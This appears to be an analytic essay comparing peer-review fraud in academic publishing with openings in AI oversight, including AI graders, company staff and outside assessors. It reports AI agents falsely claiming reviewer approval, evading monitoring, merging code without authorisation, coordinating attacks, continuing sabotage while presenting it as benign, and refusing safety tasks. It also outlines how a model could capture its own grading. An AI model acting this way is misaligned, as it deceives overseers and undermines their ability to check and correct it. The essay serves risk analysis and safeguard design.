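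Undoing a compromised grade used in training is harder than retracting a journal paper, because the grade has already influenced the model's behaviour. The company may have to return to a version saved before the compromised grader was used and retrain from there. If the affected model had graded other models or written their training examples, those models would need checking too. Companies can prepare by saving earlier versions of their models and recording which grader judged what, but the records would have to be stored where neither the grader nor anyone directing it could alter them.

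## Whether the record of publishing fraud supports a catastrophic AI threat

A journal can retract a paper years after a false reviewer approved it, but a company that has used a flawed AI model to build a stronger one may be unable to undo the result. Someone could therefore argue from the history of publishing fraud to a catastrophe caused by AI. The argument has four premises:

1. Much large-scale publishing fraud worked by taking over review.
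2. The oversight of AI has the same openings.
3. AI systems, or the people who run them, would use those openings.
4. Other checks would fail before the harm became serious and irreversible.

All four have to hold. Suppose someone thinks the claim about publishing is 95% likely, and gives the others probabilities of 70%, 30% and 10%, each assuming that the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is

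0.95 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 2%.

The numbers are invented, but the calculation helps show which ones most affect the result. Complete certainty about publishing would raise the result only to 2.1%, while increasing the last figure from 10% to 50% would raise it to 10%.

### How much publishing fraud took over review

The best figures come from Retraction Watch's database. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) uses it to analyse 46,087 retractions by ten publishers since 1997. The database lists concerns about peer review among the reasons for 10,471 of them (22.7%), and separately labels about 8,600 (19%) "compromised peer review".

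A retraction can carry both labels, so adding the two shares would count some papers twice. At each publisher, the number of retractions with at least one label is between the larger count and the sum of the two. Across the ten publishers, that puts the share between 33% and 41%. This range is probably too low, because IEEE gave little or no explanation for 9,526 of its 10,094 retractions. Without IEEE, the range is 43% to 53%.

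Other counts roughly agree. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, used a different database and linked most retractions in 2023 to fraudulent reviews. They attributed over 6,400 more to fake reviews in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, a little under half of the total for that period. In *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), MDPI, a publisher with an interest in how people read such figures, attributed 43% of 2025's retractions to compromised review, paper mills or both. It is unclear from the wording whether compromised review alone accounted for 37% of all retractions or 37% of that group, which would be about 16% of all retractions.

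These are counts of papers, and a few schemes account for many of them. Nearly all of the 354 retractions by ACM, a computing society, came from two conference proceedings in 2021. Hindawi's mass retractions make up 85% of the cases in which the database lists concerns about peer review. The labels don't show who corrupted the review. MDPI infers from its figures that rogue editors were involved, but an honest editor deceived by false reviewers would leave the same entry in the database.

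A more serious problem is that retractions are a biased sample of fraud. Review rings leave traces in a journal's records, such as shared email addresses and recurring names, and one discovery can expose a hundred papers. A scientist who forges data well enough to fool an honest referee leaves no such trace, and if nobody repeats the experiment, the journal may never retract the paper.

Fooling honest referees isn't hard, either. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five. When outsiders find a fault, journals often don't correct the paper. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a study of more than 17,000 publications reported on PubPeer, only 21.5% of which were corrected. By contrast, *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) suggests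 that publishers retract papers with fake reviews faster than plagiarised ones.

Suppose that fraudsters publish 1,000 papers, 200 by taking over review and 800 by deceiving honest referees. If journals eventually retract 30% of the first group and 3% of the second, they retract 60 and 24 papers. Takeovers would then account for 71% of the retractions but only 20% of the fraudulent papers.

The bias could also run the other way, because two authors who quietly trade good reviews leave very little evidence. Nobody knows how much fraud there is, so nobody can correct for either bias. *How to fight fake papers* reports estimates that paper mills produced between about 5% and 46% of the manuscripts submitted to particular journals, while publishers had retracted only about 0.01% of all papers from 2019 as paper-mill products. The record is strong evidence that taking over review has worked thousands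 of times, but poor evidence that most fraud gets published this way.

### Whether AI oversight has the same openings

Journals mostly rely on unpaid strangers to review papers, whereas an AI company hires its staff, knows who they are and records much of what they and its models do. These differences prevent some ways of taking over the reviewer's role but make others no harder.

| Opening | At a journal or conference | At an AI company |
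|---|---|---|
| False identity | An email address may be enough | Hard for a person, easier for an AI agent posting or reporting as another |
| Traded verdicts | Authors review one another's papers | Models grade related models, and rewards can teach them leniency |
| Assignment | The editor chooses the reviewers | The company chooses the graders, the staff and usually the outside assessor |
| Infiltration | Volunteers can become guest editors with little vetting | Recruits face more vetting, but a new model can take over grading as soon as it is ready |
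| Dependence | Publishers may earn money from each accepted paper | The company earns money from releases, and assessors need its permission to see anything |

An outsider would therefore find it harder to infiltrate an AI company's review process than a journal's. But the company has more control over its own reviewers than any author has over a journal's.

AI agents have already falsified approvals in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2% and severe misreporting of success in about 2% (the two may overlap). Some agents merged code without authorisation, and others falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. A project that accepted such a claim on trust would in effect have let the agent approve its own work. Checking the review agent's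 own record would expose the false claim, provided the coding agent couldn't change that record.

Logs are the biggest advantage AI companies have over journals. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning, and that current models still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct from people. Rein warns that companies should treat whatever an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display it.

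The advantage may also be shrinking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The monitor is typically another advanced model, which may miss the same faults as the model it watches.

### Whether AI systems would use them

AISI has directly tested whether models would sabotage research meant to make AI safer, and shared early results in November 2025. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe this first round, which covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model simulated the user and the results of the assistant's actions.

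The tasks included writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors to watch a model in use. Many aimed to make a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report people to the authorities. In some, the assistant was itself the model to be changed. If it had picked a weak monitor for itself, it would have been choosing its own reviewer.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read a subset of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four models. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused safety tasks openly, which slows the research but doesn't deceive anyone.

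An important limit of the result is that some models mentioned they might be in a test. Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model could tell the simulation from AISI's real use of Claude only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the sabotage tasks, models could usually tell the difference when asked, often because the work was more sensitive than what real users had requested. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* adds that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

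In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* again reported no spontaneous sabotage, this time from four newer Claude models tested on an expanded set of 297 scenarios. But a model that completes 297 independent tasks without sabotage could still have a true sabotage rate as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 100 acts of sabotage over 10,000 similar tasks.

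In a second test, AISI gave the models a record of work in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Models may rarely encounter such a record in practice, although companies do have agents take over each other's work. An agent assigned to check work fails as a reviewer if it continues sabotage it should report, even if it would never start any itself.

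These results don't settle how later models behave. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks and that Mythos 5 attempted a real one in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers another real case, in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate their attack on Hugging Face.

There is therefore good evidence that some models will fake approval or collude when something blocks their task. There is much less evidence that a model would seek a reviewer's position to use it later, which is closer to the behavior the catastrophic argument depends on.

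### Whether the companies would use them

A company's leaders have a more familiar motive, because a favourable verdict lets them release a product before their competitors do. They already have the means, since they appoint the staff, write the graders' instructions and decide what an outside assessor sees. No public evidence shows that an AI company has deliberately rigged a safety review. The best evidence that companies sometimes do such things comes from other industries, such as KPMG's use of stolen inspection lists.

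The public record does show that AI companies have influence over their assessors. In its pilot study of four companies in early 2026, METR let any of them withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also says it needs good working relationships with companies, which affected how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. This was a small concession, and METR stands by its conclusions. But the right to withdraw silently could bias the public record, because a company that expected a bad report could quit without the public knowing.

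A company can also keep quiet about what it finds. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to share solutions to tasks and made an account resembling an administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it became public. Late disclosure keeps evidence from outside reviewers who might have asked harder questions, although it doesn't take over anyone's review.

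Company leaders who tilt a review presumably don't want a catastrophe, which would harm them too. They are more likely to persuade themselves that the risk is small. An AI system with its own goals might not have that reason to hold back. So the company is probably more likely than an AI system to take over a review, but a takeover by an AI system could be harder to limit.

### Whether the other checks would fail in time

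Publishing fraud is least informative about catastrophic AI threats. False papers can do serious harm when doctors rely on them, but other scientists can still test a paper's claims however it got published. Correction is slow, as *Bioengineered* shows, but a journal can retract a paper even after ten years.

Whether an AI company can reverse a decision depends on what it has done with the model. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A successor trained on bad advice is a harder case. AISI warns that misconduct in safety research could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. If the company knew about the fault, it could delete the successor and train another from an earlier version. But if finding the fault takes a year and the company builds a new model every four months, it will have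 three more generations to check, and the later ones may have written much of the code used for checking.

Other safeguards still have to fail for this to become a catastrophe. Companies monitor models in use, security teams watch for stolen data and unexplained use of computing power, and outsiders notice attacks on their own systems. METR's pilot study concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make it highly robust.

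That counts against a catastrophe from the models of early 2026. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding applies only for a short time. In November, METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low.

### A decision to let a stronger model build the next one

Suppose a company has trained a strong new model and must decide whether to let it help build the next one. AI graders test the model and read transcripts of its work. Company staff study the results and advise the executive who decides. An outside assessor reviews the company's account of the risks. The model occasionally weakens the safety tests it writes, which is a serious fault.

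| Seat | How an AI system could control it | How the company's leaders could control it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI graders | The new model, or one it helped train, does the grading | They choose a lenient grader or change its instructions | Planted faults chosen by outsiders, or a grader from another developer |
| Company staff | By coercing or manipulating someone, which is difficult to sustain | They replace or overrule people who object | Written records of dissent, and protected whistleblowers |
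| Outside assessor | By controlling an AI tool that does most of the assessor's analysis | They choose the assessor, limit its access or end the contract | The assessor's public account of what it requested and didn't get |

An AI system might need to take over only the graders' role. If the staff and the assessor both rely on the graders' results, they can be entirely honest and still be misled into approving the model. An assessor may have little other evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review for METR solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and called the review relatively lightweight, although a later agreement with Anthropic gives METR far more access.

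Suppose the graders miss the fault 20% of the time, the staff 30% and the assessor 40%, and any one of them can stop the decision. The table gives the chance that the company goes ahead.

| | Honest graders | Graders' seat occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and assessor examine the model themselves | 2.4% | 12% |
| Staff and assessor rely on the graders | 20% | 100% |

The top row assumes that the three make their mistakes independently and that the assessor can stop the decision, a power assessors seldom have. If the assessor can only criticise the decision, the figures in that row rise to 6% and 30%.

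The company's leaders may not need to take over any reviewer's role, because they can ignore the reviewers' advice. They would have a reason to control the reviewers if they needed a favourable report for a regulator, the board or the public. They would then want the assessor's role most, since outsiders trust the assessor's verdict more than the company's own.

Several safeguards would work against both kinds of adversary. Staff and the assessor could read a random sample of the model's raw transcripts, from logs that neither the model nor the managers who want the release can alter. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed would leave time for this, but it would achieve little if everyone only reread the graders' summary.

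### Error and haste as the likelier cause

A sceptic can accept this example and still expect the company to fail through ordinary error. In the table, relying on the graders raises the chance of a bad decision from 2.4% to 20% even without an adversary. The referees who missed the planted errors in 1998 were not corrupt, and AISI's misconfigured tasks contributed to some of the misconduct in July. Moody calls talk of "rogue" agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other issues. On the sceptic's view, companies should worry about deadlines, poor tests and tired staff before infiltrated reviews.

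The sceptic is probably right about what will cause the next bad decision, but a less common cause can do more harm. Honest reviewers who make a mistake have no reason to hide it and will usually help correct it. An adversary can choose the decision that matters most, approve everything else correctly and remove the evidence afterwards. Haste also makes a takeover easier, because a reviewer with no time to check has to trust whoever supplies the results.

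The two concerns lead to many of the same safeguards. Independent evidence, for example, lowers the chance of a bad decision in both columns of the table. But a company worried only about error might let the model's developers choose the test cases and keep the logs, which is what an adversary would want.

### A reviewer that approves its successors

The most worrying possibility is that a single takeover could sustain itself. A flawed model grades and approves a successor with the same flaw, and that successor then does the same for the next model. Each generation may be better at hiding the flaw.

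Something similar happened in publishing, where the paper mill that invented mathematicians used its accepted papers to establish more false reviewers.

However, each new generation is another chance to catch the flaw. If checks outside the loop have a 30% chance of finding it in each generation, the flaw survives five generations with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and ten with probability 3%. The paper mill didn't control the universities, so its scheme depended on nobody asking them whether its mathematicians existed.

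This reply assumes that the checks stay as good as they were. If the chance of detection falls from 30% to 20%, 10%, 5% and then 2% as the models improve, the flaw has a 47% chance of surviving all five generations. AISI's report that models are becoming harder to monitor makes such a decline plausible, though it doesn't show how fast the chance of detection would fall.

A company can break the loop by keeping at least one grader that neither the current model nor its predecessors helped train, and by having people outside the company choose the test cases. That grader would probably be weaker than the model it judges, so it might miss subtle faults that a newer grader could find.
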